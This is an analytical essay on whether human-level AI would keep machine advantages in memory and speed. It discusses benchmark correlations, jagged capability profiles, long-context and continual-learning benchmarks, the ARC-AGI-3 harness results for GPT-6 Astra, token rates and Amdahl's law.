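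The factor may be weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer thinks this is because developers stopped following the same method and began to specialise, for example in step-by-step reasoning or programming. But the groups are small, and higher scores may explain some of the fall. The average rose from 59% to 80%, and a test distinguishes less well between models as they approach full marks. Krakauer had enough scores for only four models released after September 2024, too few for a statistical test.

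Krakauer also thinks the general factor hides trade-offs. After subtracting it, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor. Subtracting it therefore leaves each model with five scores that must add up to roughly zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, that alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

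A strong general factor also does not measure how close AI is to human level. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 in common sense, on a scale where people score 60 in both. The two abilities are perfectly correlated across the models, but the best model is far better than people at mathematics and worse at common sense.

This example also helps resolve an apparent conflict between Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Her evidence is that a single model can solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another. That is compatible with Krakauer's evidence that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others.

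The argument that machines will go far beyond people may not need a general human level. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates it using two capacities, G and H. As G grows, the ability to create systems with more G grows at least in proportion. H is a capacity we care about that rises when G rises enough. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G should keep rising, and H with it, unless something intervenes. Such a system could be worse than people at many other things.

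The restatement makes the argument depend on correlations between capacities. Chalmers accepts that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines, and that an explosion in programming ability might do little for wisdom or happiness. He replies that the correlations need to hold only within some type of system that people can build. Krakauer's results give Chalmers mild support. Even after the correction for release date, all five sets of scores, including programming, rose together. But the scores come from language models within a limited range of ability, and the argument works only if the correlation continues well past the human range.

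### What follows from a jagged profile

Jaggedness describes how unevenly AI abilities compare with human ones. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe the systems of the time. Mollick and his co-authors had written in 2023 of a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem equally hard. The Yale Review essay gives an example in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems.

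If AI progress stays jagged, the first system to match people at everything will already be better than them at many things. As an illustration, an invented system might have five abilities, each scored against a human standard of 100.

| Ability | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 300 | 330 | 360 |
| Mathematics | 150 | 190 | 230 |
| Programming | 110 | 150 | 190 |
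| Planning a long project | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 40 | 70 | 100 |

Under a strict definition, which requires at least 100 in every ability, the system becomes AGI in the fourth year, when its weakest ability reaches 100. By then it is slightly better than people at planning and far better at recall, mathematics and programming. Nobody has to add machine advantages afterwards, because the system gained them while its weaker abilities caught up.

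Under a looser definition, the same system qualifies much earlier. At the start, its average is already 134 and it is above human level in three of its five abilities, but it can't yet learn an unfamiliar job well enough to replace the person who does it. The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues caps each ability at full marks, so very high performance in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. With such a cap, the invented system would score 82% at the start, 92% after two years and 100% after four. But a score of 100% doesn't show how far above human level the system is.

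The argument assumes that a system keeps its strengths while developers repair its weaknesses. Goldfeder and colleagues would point out that training for one task can damage another. Perhaps raising learning to 100 would unavoidably lower recall to 150 and mathematics to 120, but the system would still be better than people at both. It would be merely human-level only if it lost its entire lead in every other ability just as it caught up in the last one, which seems unlikely. Gubrud's 1997 expectation that real machines would bypass human equivalence therefore looks well founded, at least for strict definitions.

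The first AGI would not necessarily be a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. In the fourth year, the hypothetical system is no better than a person at learning an unfamiliar job. A research project that depended mainly on learning new techniques might go little better with this system than with a human researcher, however many facts the system could recall.

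Some of the machine's lead also shrinks when people have their usual tools. Krakauer compares testing a modern AI without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. By the same reasoning, a machine's recall and arithmetic should be compared with those of a person using a search engine and a spreadsheet. The remaining lead would be in tasks where having thousands of facts in mind at once is better than looking them up one at a time.

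### Whether human generality and machine strengths combine

An AI that is strong in some abilities and weak in others might be unable to fix its last weaknesses without losing the advantages of being a machine. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) objects to the assumption that an AI could surpass human generality while keeping a computer's speed, precision and programmability. She describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest. She argues that general intelligence evolved largely so that people could function in social groups, and that supposed defects such as irrational biases may be part of what makes it general. She says she can't prove this.

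She borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who asks in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) whether a thinking computer could add fast and answers "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but the person can't load a grocery bill into them and read off the total. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic of the hardware it runs on.

Language models partly support Hofstadter's view. A model's hardware performs billions of multiplications to produce each token, but the model can't simply use them to work out a sum in its text, and it can get a long calculation wrong. Developers can connect it to a calculator or let it write and run a short program. It can then add fast, much as a person with a calculator does, but without having to press the keys. The barrier Hofstadter described is therefore easy to get around for any task that engineers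 can hand to ordinary software.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists neglecting the body as one of four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. Discover quotes her as saying it is "not at all clear" that one can separate attributes such as emotion, selfhood and common sense. In the 2026 essay, she adds that people actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, while a language model has no body and no desires of its own. She grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds.

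In a podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI so far. The host, Steven Strogatz, reminded her that five years earlier she had said machines could not transfer their brilliance to other domains. She answered that she didn't know how to apply the idea of transfer to a model trained on everything, especially in a field like mathematics. An AI had recently solved a long-standing geometry problem by combining two parts of mathematics, and she considered that kind of combination creative. But she thought it clear that no model had been trained on everything to do with being human.

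Those who think the strengths do combine can point to systems already in use. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* argues that AI models are broadly capable, that they approach or exceed individual human skill at a growing range of cognitive tasks, and that AGI "may already be here". These models also write far faster than people do. If broad competence required human emotions or a human body, they should not have become this capable. Mitchell can answer that competence at many tasks is not general intelligence. Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports her view that cognitive scientists mean something much broader by intelligence than solving tasks.

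Mitchell's objection is stronger against some machine advantages than others. Even if she is right that human intelligence is integrated, and general intelligence needs emotions and biases, an exact emulation of a human brain would have them. Its owners could still copy it and, as Chalmers notes, run it on faster hardware, so the objection does little to rule out advantages in speed or copying. It is a more serious problem for precision, freedom from bias and easy modification, because those would require engineers to change or remove parts on which the rest might depend. Tirelessness is somewhere in between, since an emulation would inherit human boredom, as Sotala pointed out.

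To make her case, Mitchell would have to identify an ability that stays below human level however much developers improve training, and rises only when a system acquires a body or desires of its own. She would also have to show that the system loses speed or precision as a result. The kiwi problems show only that models were unreliable, and better training might fix that without giving them feelings.

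The other side would have to show that one system can do whole jobs at human level, including the unfamiliar and open-ended parts, while staying fast and accurate. In the interview, Mitchell recalled Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 that nobody should train as a radiologist, because AI would take over the work within five years. Radiologists are now in short supply, although AI can beat doctors on image-reading benchmarks. The shortage is suggestive but not decisive, because demand for scans and rules about who may sign off a diagnosis also affect how many radiologists hospitals need.

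Benchmark scores would be better evidence if researchers used the controls from psychology that Mitchell recommends. One AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but researchers found that it could still answer them without the diagrams. It had apparently learned associations between the wording of the questions and the correct answers. A convincing test of the combined claim would include such controls, use problems that differ from anything in the training data, and record the system's speed and errors in the same trial.

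## Memory

Memory covers several abilities, and a machine can be far ahead of people in one while lacking another. A hard disk, for example, has a huge capacity and returns every file exactly, but it doesn't learn anything from the files. Working memory holds and manipulates what someone is thinking about at the moment, such as two prices to add up. Long-term storage keeps new experiences available the next day or the next year. Retrieval recovers stored information, ideally without muddling or inventing any of it. Capacity is the amount that can be stored.

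### Human memory in figures

In the list of machine advantages that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom puts human working memory at no more than four or five chunks of information. He cites one estimate that human long-term memory holds about a billion bits, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a low-end smartphone.

A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to most Americans and three to someone who has never heard of the agency. Psychologists agree that working memory can hold only a small number of chunks, but the number depends on the test. George Miller put it at seven, plus or minus two, in 1956. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four when people are kept from rehearsing or grouping the items. Researchers still dispute whether the brain has a fixed number of slots or divides one limited resource among the items. Because chunks vary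 in content, the figure can't be converted reliably into bits or tokens, and Bostrom himself warns against comparing working memory directly with a computer's RAM.

The billion bits are much less certain. The estimate comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 used experiments to work out how fast people take in information they can later show they remember, allowed for forgetting, and extended the result over a lifetime. His figure therefore covers what people can demonstrate they know rather than what the brain could physically store. If the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons and each holds a single bit, the total is 100,000 times Landauer's. The same ambiguity applies to machines. At 16 bits per weight, the nine billion weights of a small language model take up 144 billion bits, but nobody thinks each bit is a separate piece of knowledge.

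Bostrom's conclusion about raw capacity still holds. Even 100 trillion bits is only 12.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, and a computer's owner can add more disks. The other three abilities are harder for machines.

### Where a language model keeps what it knows

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can take in new information only through its context window. If a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts, the model can use that information for the rest of the conversation but will not have it when she starts a new one.

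Developers work around this by storing information outside the model. The harness saves a note about the allergy, searches its notes when the user returns, and copies the relevant one into the new context window. The same method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model consult company documents or the web. But the model still hasn't learned the way a person does, through changes that experience makes in the brain, partly during sleep. If the search misses the note, the model responds as if Monday's conversation had never happened.

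Developers now advertise context windows of up to millions of tokens, according to *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The software vendor Beam AI lists GPT-6 Astra's window as 1.05 million tokens, more than enough for all of *War and Peace*. No person can hold a text that long in mind word for word, so machines are far ahead on this measure. However, the size of the window doesn't show how much of the text a model can use.

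### How well models use a long context

*ATLAS* tested 26 models at eight input lengths, from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. In one task, the model must connect eight related items placed at different points in a long text. Others require combining scattered facts, following links in a graph, answering questions about a codebase, or classifying a new example after reading many labelled ones. For each ability, Huang and colleagues averaged the scores over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens and again over all lengths up to 1 million. They then combined the results across abilities into an overall score.

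Extending the range to 1 million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7, run without step-by-step reasoning, lost 60.5%. The average is a rough guide because part of the overall score comes from tests of fixed length, which makes the decline look smaller. But the testers also cut the middle out of texts too long for a model's window, so some of the losses come from models that never received the whole text.

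The losses also varied widely by task within a single model. GPT-5.2 scored 88 on the eight-item retrieval task over the shorter range and 47 over the longer one, but it still scored 98 at learning from labelled examples. A model can apparently retain the general pattern in a long text while losing track of particular facts in it.

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) separate three uses of a long context. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after the cups have been shuffled. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations, such as a chess player's style, and using it to predict the next case. They tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks by writing code.

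The leading commercial models were close to perfect on recall at 512,000 tokens. This is compatible with *ATLAS*, because the recall tests were easier than the eight-item task, which Huang and colleagues had chosen for its difficulty. On the cup game and two similar tasks, the same commercial models often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. Among models that Yen and colleagues compared at different lengths, performance on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. A person with enough time could solve every state-tracking task perfectly, since each step is simple.

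A model's accuracy also depends on where a fact appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle, even in contexts of 16,000 tokens or less. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models from earlier in the year did well on basic versions of the tasks, but their performance collapsed as the questions became harder, even though the context was no longer than before. Length and difficulty both make it harder for a model to use its context, and the advertised window size measures only length.

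### A zero for long-term storage

In the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage and four out of ten each for retrieval and working memory. This is nearly the opposite of the usual claim that a human-level machine would have a far better memory than a person.

Storage has three parts: linking previously unrelated things (four points), remembering the gist of stories and events (three), and remembering things exactly (three). Most people would find the test questions easy. Examples include the name of someone they met yesterday and an address a friend mentioned earlier in the day.

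For retrieval, GPT-5 earned four of the six points for fluency, which covers tasks like listing many uses for a pencil, but none of the four for accuracy. One example question asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. He never fought one, so a model that invents a strategy has failed to distinguish learned facts from plausible guesses. The low working-memory score has more to do with perception than with how much the model can hold, since GPT-5 got full marks for text but only one of four points for images and video and neither of the two for sound.

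Hendrycks and colleagues think long context windows hide the weakness behind the models' score of zero for long-term memory storage. Developers load an entire codebase or a long history into the window because the model cannot remember it otherwise. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. The researchers similarly object that search tools make up for unreliable recall but give the model no lasting record of its own experience. They suggest instead adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

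People also rely on notebooks and search engines, but a person who loses a notebook still remembers much of what was in it, and someone who has kept notes on a job for a month has usually become better at the job. If external memory also made a machine better at its job, it would matter much less that the machine's weights stayed the same. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether external memory does this.

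Retrieval has become more accurate, although the size of the improvement depends on who measures it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92%. This rate covers only the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a false answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. On OpenAI's internal test the rate was 4.2%, but two Stanford researchers found almost no details of how the company ran it.

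### Learning on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on a series of related problems in each of six fields, including software engineering, poker and disease outbreak forecasting. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. It can run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

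To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivered:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, the gain is 15 out of a possible 60, or 25%.

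The best result, a gain of 25.4%, came from the simplest method, which was to keep the whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, a system called ACE that maintains a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% and cost more than any other, at $62.80 per run. The systems often kept an early mistaken assumption despite feedback, or relied too much on the last few problems.

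Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE, but not for Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and looks up the most relevant ones. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for the full history. The tests also used series of only tens of problems. In a longer series, the full history must eventually exceed any context window, after which dedicated systems might do better.

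None of these systems changed its weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared changing weights with note-taking on the same tasks, which were puzzles where the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each system saw 25 rules over 200 puzzles, and each rule returned at intervals with new grids. Each wrong answer and each extra example requested carried a one-point penalty, and failing a puzzle carried a 16-point penalty. At the end, the researchers froze the system and tested it on 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with unfamiliar ones. They then calculated what share of the penalty points it avoided compared with the same system starting from nothing.

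| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash: its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes, with expert guidance on what to save | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: the examples it had asked for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B: changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Notes and programs could save a great deal when an old rule returned, but none of the savings on new rules were clearly different from zero. Only the model with updated weights had become better at the puzzles in general.

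Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen, the smaller model, to imitate what GLM would have done in the same position, rather than to learn from its own experience. GLM also had access to expert guidance that Qwen never saw. Part of the 29% may therefore be GLM's ability passed on to a weaker model. The training methods they tried without such a teacher failed. They showed that updated weights can hold a general skill that notes do not, but a frontier system has no stronger model to imitate. On this evidence, continual learning from a system's own experience, which is what people do, remains unsolved.

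### Astra and the two harnesses

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on what a model is allowed to remember within a task. Each environment in the test is a turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same weights in two harnesses.

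In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. These were very compact, in an algebraic shorthand it had devised to record object positions and next moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, so the model could refer back to it. When a conversation grew long, this harness compacted it instead of dropping parts of it.

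The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, probably because Astra then has to work out much of the game again at each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described this problem in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and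 summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

OpenAI's version limited the window to 175,000 tokens, which kept it about the same size because most of the text in these games comes to about one token per character. Sol therefore did better because of what was in its window, not because the window was larger.

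In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort was set to none, so Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Either the setting does not remove hidden reasoning entirely, or much of the benefit comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the history. The published scores do not separate these two explanations, so they do not show that preserved reasoning accounts for the whole gap.

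It is debatable which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter arguably only gives Astra what every human player had. But ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, using whatever notes it decides to keep. The standard harness is also better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The Next Web points out that early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

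Neither result is evidence of long-term storage. Both harnesses carry information from one move to the next, but the model's weights stay the same. If Astra played the same game a week later, it would have to discover the rules again unless someone had saved the record and put it back in the context window. A person would probably retain some of the skill. In AGI Score terms, the gap between the results is mainly about working memory. It shows that a model with good working memory can learn an unfamiliar game very efficiently. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

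### What a larger working memory would buy

Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can only work through by slow calculation. A person checking how a dozen medicines interact has to compare a few at a time and write down the results, while a mind that could hold all twelve at once might immediately see which combination was dangerous.

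People with larger working memories tend to do better on tests of reasoning, which offers some support for the idea that a larger working memory would help a machine reason. But people differ by a few chunks at most, so the pattern may not extend to a mind that holds thousands.

Language models are the closest thing to a test of the idea that machine memory adds to human-level ability, and the best evidence for it is GPT-5.2's score of 98 at learning from labelled examples. No person could keep a million tokens of examples in mind while classifying the next case. Some strong models in *LEAPS* also learned patterns better with more observations, at least up to a point.

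Beyond that point the models did worse, even though more evidence should have made the task easier. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, was given 128,000 tokens of market data and had to infer a relationship from it. It generalized from a simple pattern in the first two examples, ignored the rest, and gave the wrong answer. On the cup game, models tended to write out every swap in turn until they reached their output limit, although a larger working memory was supposed to make this slow calculation unnecessary.

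However, the cup game is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it looks. Knowing where three balls are takes very little memory. The hard part is updating their positions hundreds of times without a mistake, and a larger working memory would not help much with that. Pattern learning is closer to what he had in mind, because the relationship exists only across many observations taken together.

A larger context window can also reduce a model's performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared versions of two model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, that developers had built for long and short contexts. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. These models are fairly small, and developers may find ways to avoid the loss.

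None of this refutes Bostrom, since a context window may not be a working memory in his sense. The window limits how much text a model can consult at once. The ability he describes depends on how many parts of that text a mind can relate to one another in a single step, and that number could be small even in a model with a window of a million tokens. A direct test would use problems like the one with the twelve medicines, keep the text short, increase the number of things that interact, and forbid the model to write out intermediate steps. If the model stayed accurate well past the point where people need pencil and paper, that would be good evidence that a machine can have the kind of grasp Bostrom had in mind.

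## Speed

The usual argument that machines will think much faster than people starts by comparing neurons with computer hardware. In the list of machine advantages that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals per second and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles per second, which is ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while computers can send them optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, which is 2.5 million times as fast. If a computer thought ten million times as fast as a person, it could do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

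Hardware that performs each operation faster than a neuron does not think faster by the same factor, because a step of thought takes many operations and the brain performs a huge number of them at once. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred operations in a row. Recognising a friend's face therefore takes at most about a hundred steps, but vast numbers of neurons work in parallel at each one. A single processor core has to do most of that work one operation after another.

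As a rough estimate, suppose the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the lower end of the range that Hutter (2012) gives in *Can Intelligence Explode?* A 2 GHz processor that did one operation per cycle would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, to do what the brain does in one second, even though its parts are ten million times as fast as neurons.

Engineers would use many processors, but nobody knows how many operations per second a mind needs. Sotala cites an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> for emulating a brain in real time, and estimates as low as 10<sup>11</sup> for an AGI that doesn't imitate the brain's biology. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would run a mind at a hundred times human speed if thinking at human speed required 10<sup>16</sup>. If it required 10<sup>25</sup>, the same computer would take almost four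 months to run one second of thought.

Faster signals may increase a mind's possible size more than its speed. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

### Reading, writing and waiting

It is more useful to compare how long people and machines take over the same task. English-speaking adults typically read silently at about 240 words per minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 50. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second with its reasoning set to maximum. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the conversion is:

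54 tokens per second × 60 seconds × 0.75 words per token = 2,430 words per minute

Astra therefore writes almost 50 times as fast as a person types and ten times as fast as a person reads. These rates change with the hardware and the number of customers using it. Another comparison by Artificial Analysis lists 45 tokens per second for the same setting, or about 2,000 words per minute. Claude Opus 5 writes at 52.8 tokens per second, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that is about two and a half times as fast.

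A language model that generates 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token. A 2 GHz processor goes through 40 million cycles in that time, so the many cycles needed for each token use up most of the ten-million-fold speed advantage that Bostrom gives processors over neurons.

A high token rate doesn't guarantee a quick answer, because many models write out a long chain of reasoning first. LMSpeed, a site that compares models, lists GPT-5 as starting its answer after 62.85 seconds and then writing 109.6 tokens per second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts after 1.28 seconds and writes 47 tokens per second. For an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, GPT-5 would take 67 seconds and Sonnet 12. Including the wait, GPT-5 averages about 330 words per minute, only about twice as fast as a person talks. GPT-5 was probably using long reasoning and Sonnet little or none, so these figures are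 better evidence of how much time reasoning adds than of which model is faster.

On harder tasks the delay can be much longer. Artificial Analysis also measures how long a model spends writing per task in its Intelligence Index, not counting the initial wait. Astra took 19.2 minutes at the maximum setting and 9.4 minutes at the next one down. The fair comparison is with the time a competent person needs to finish the same task. At 45 tokens per second, Astra writes about 39,000 words in 19.2 minutes, which would take a person 13 hours to type, but a person wouldn't type that much to do the task.

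Models are slower still when they operate other software, since they must look at the screen, choose an action, wait for the program to respond and look again. In simulations by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures only compare Astra with an earlier model, so they don't show whether it can do many time-consuming chores faster than its users can, as OpenAI claims.

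Models have their clearest speed advantage in reading, because they can process the tokens of a prompt together instead of one at a time. A person would need more than five hours to read 100,000 tokens, while a model can typically begin its answer within a few minutes. Epoch AI timed two GPT-5.6 models and found that the wait rose more and more steeply as prompts got longer. This is consistent with part of the processing time growing with the square of the prompt's length, so that doubling the prompt would quadruple that part. Two Claude models that Epoch tested behaved very differently.

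### Why GPT-5 scored three out of ten

Despite these rates, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only three of the ten points for speed in the AGI Score. They use ten tests of simple tasks, each worth one point, which a model earns by being at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. GPT-5 passed on reading, writing and arithmetic. It failed on scanning for a target, comparing items side by side, reacting to a signal, choosing between responses, spotting small differences, judging which of two things is larger, and moving a mouse pointer.

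The test questions are very easy. One asks the system to say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction. Another asks whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger, and another has the system draw as many circles as it can with a virtual mouse in 30 seconds. GPT-5 often thinks for a long time before it answers, and that time counts even when the task needs no thought. Several of the tests use images or sound, which GPT-5 handled slowly.

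Each point is all or nothing. A model gets no extra credit for writing 50 times as fast as a person, and it loses the same point whether it reacts slightly too slowly or a minute too late. The score therefore counts the simple tasks on which a model keeps up with people, and it is a poor guide to how soon the model would finish a long piece of work. A model with three points might draft a contract much faster than a lawyer but would react too slowly to drive a car safely.

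### Serial speed, throughput and Amdahl's law

Most of the tests that GPT-5 failed depend on reaction time, the delay before a system responds. Serial speed is how fast it completes steps that each depend on the one before, such as the lines of a proof. Throughput is the total work it finishes in a given time. A company that runs a thousand conversations at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second, but running them at once doesn't make any customer's answer arrive sooner.

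Throughput is usually much easier to raise than serial speed. A company can run more conversations at once by buying more processors, but a single chain of reasoning goes faster only if each step takes less time or some steps can run in parallel. Sotala noted in 2012 that computing power was already growing more through extra processors than through faster ones, so a mind's speed might increase much less than the raw power of its hardware.

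Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the work that processors can share and *n* is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes one processor ten hours and only nine of those hours can be shared, so *f* is 0.9. With ten processors, the nine hours shrink to 0.9 and the whole job takes 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred processors make it 9.2 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. Adding processors never shortens the remaining hour, so the speed-up never reaches 10.

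John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that most of the extra work can be split among the processors. With a hundred processors and the same ten hours, the owner in the example could do 901 hours' worth of work, about 90 times as much as before. A weather service might use the extra processors to make a more detailed forecast in the same time. Sotala suggests that a mind with more parallel power might similarly follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in making a decision, which would be more like having a larger working memory than thinking faster.

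### Research that has to wait for experiments

The same reasoning applies to a project in which part of the time goes to thinking and part to experiments in the physical world. If experiments take up a share *p* of the time, and the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
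|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a chemistry project takes 100 weeks, 30 of them spent on experiments, thinking ten times as fast would shorten it to 37 weeks. Thinking a hundred times as fast would shorten it only to a little under 31, because the experiments would still take 30 weeks.

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thought would not greatly accelerate progress, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. His view is summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book. He is probably right about a five-year clinical trial, and about any field where most of the time goes to growing, building or observing things. His objection is much weaker in mathematics, where researchers spend almost no time on experiments.

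The table also assumes that faster thinkers would run the same experiments as slower ones. But they could spend what amounts to months analysing each result before ordering the next test, and they might replace some tests with calculation. If the chemists needed only 15 weeks of experiments instead of 30, and thought a hundred times as fast, the project would take just under 16 weeks, making them more than six times as fast as before rather than 3.3 times. How far this can go depends on the field and on how long equipment takes to build, and Amdahl's formula can't predict it. Sotala names build time as a possible limit on the speed explosion, in which fast machines keep designing faster computers.

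### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading guide, contrasts this with his "quality superintelligence". A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice at any speed, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

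Bostrom, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), imagines an emulated brain that runs at 10,000 times the speed of a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since five hours at that speed amount to nearly six years of thinking, but a biology thesis would take longer because the mind would have to wait for experiments. Bostrom adds that such a mind could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem to it like about 75 minutes.

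Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years. The example suggests that speed may not make up for a lack of quality, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. Hutter similarly notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But a dog has no language and can't write anything down, so its thousandth year of thought builds on very little from the first. A human-level mind could record its work and build on it. The example is therefore better evidence that speed doesn't create missing abilities than that a person would gain little from a thousand extra years.

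Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so a mind that gets faster without changing in any other relevant way does not become more intelligent. This is a decision about how to use the word "intelligence", and it lets him treat growth in speed and growth in intelligence as separate possibilities.

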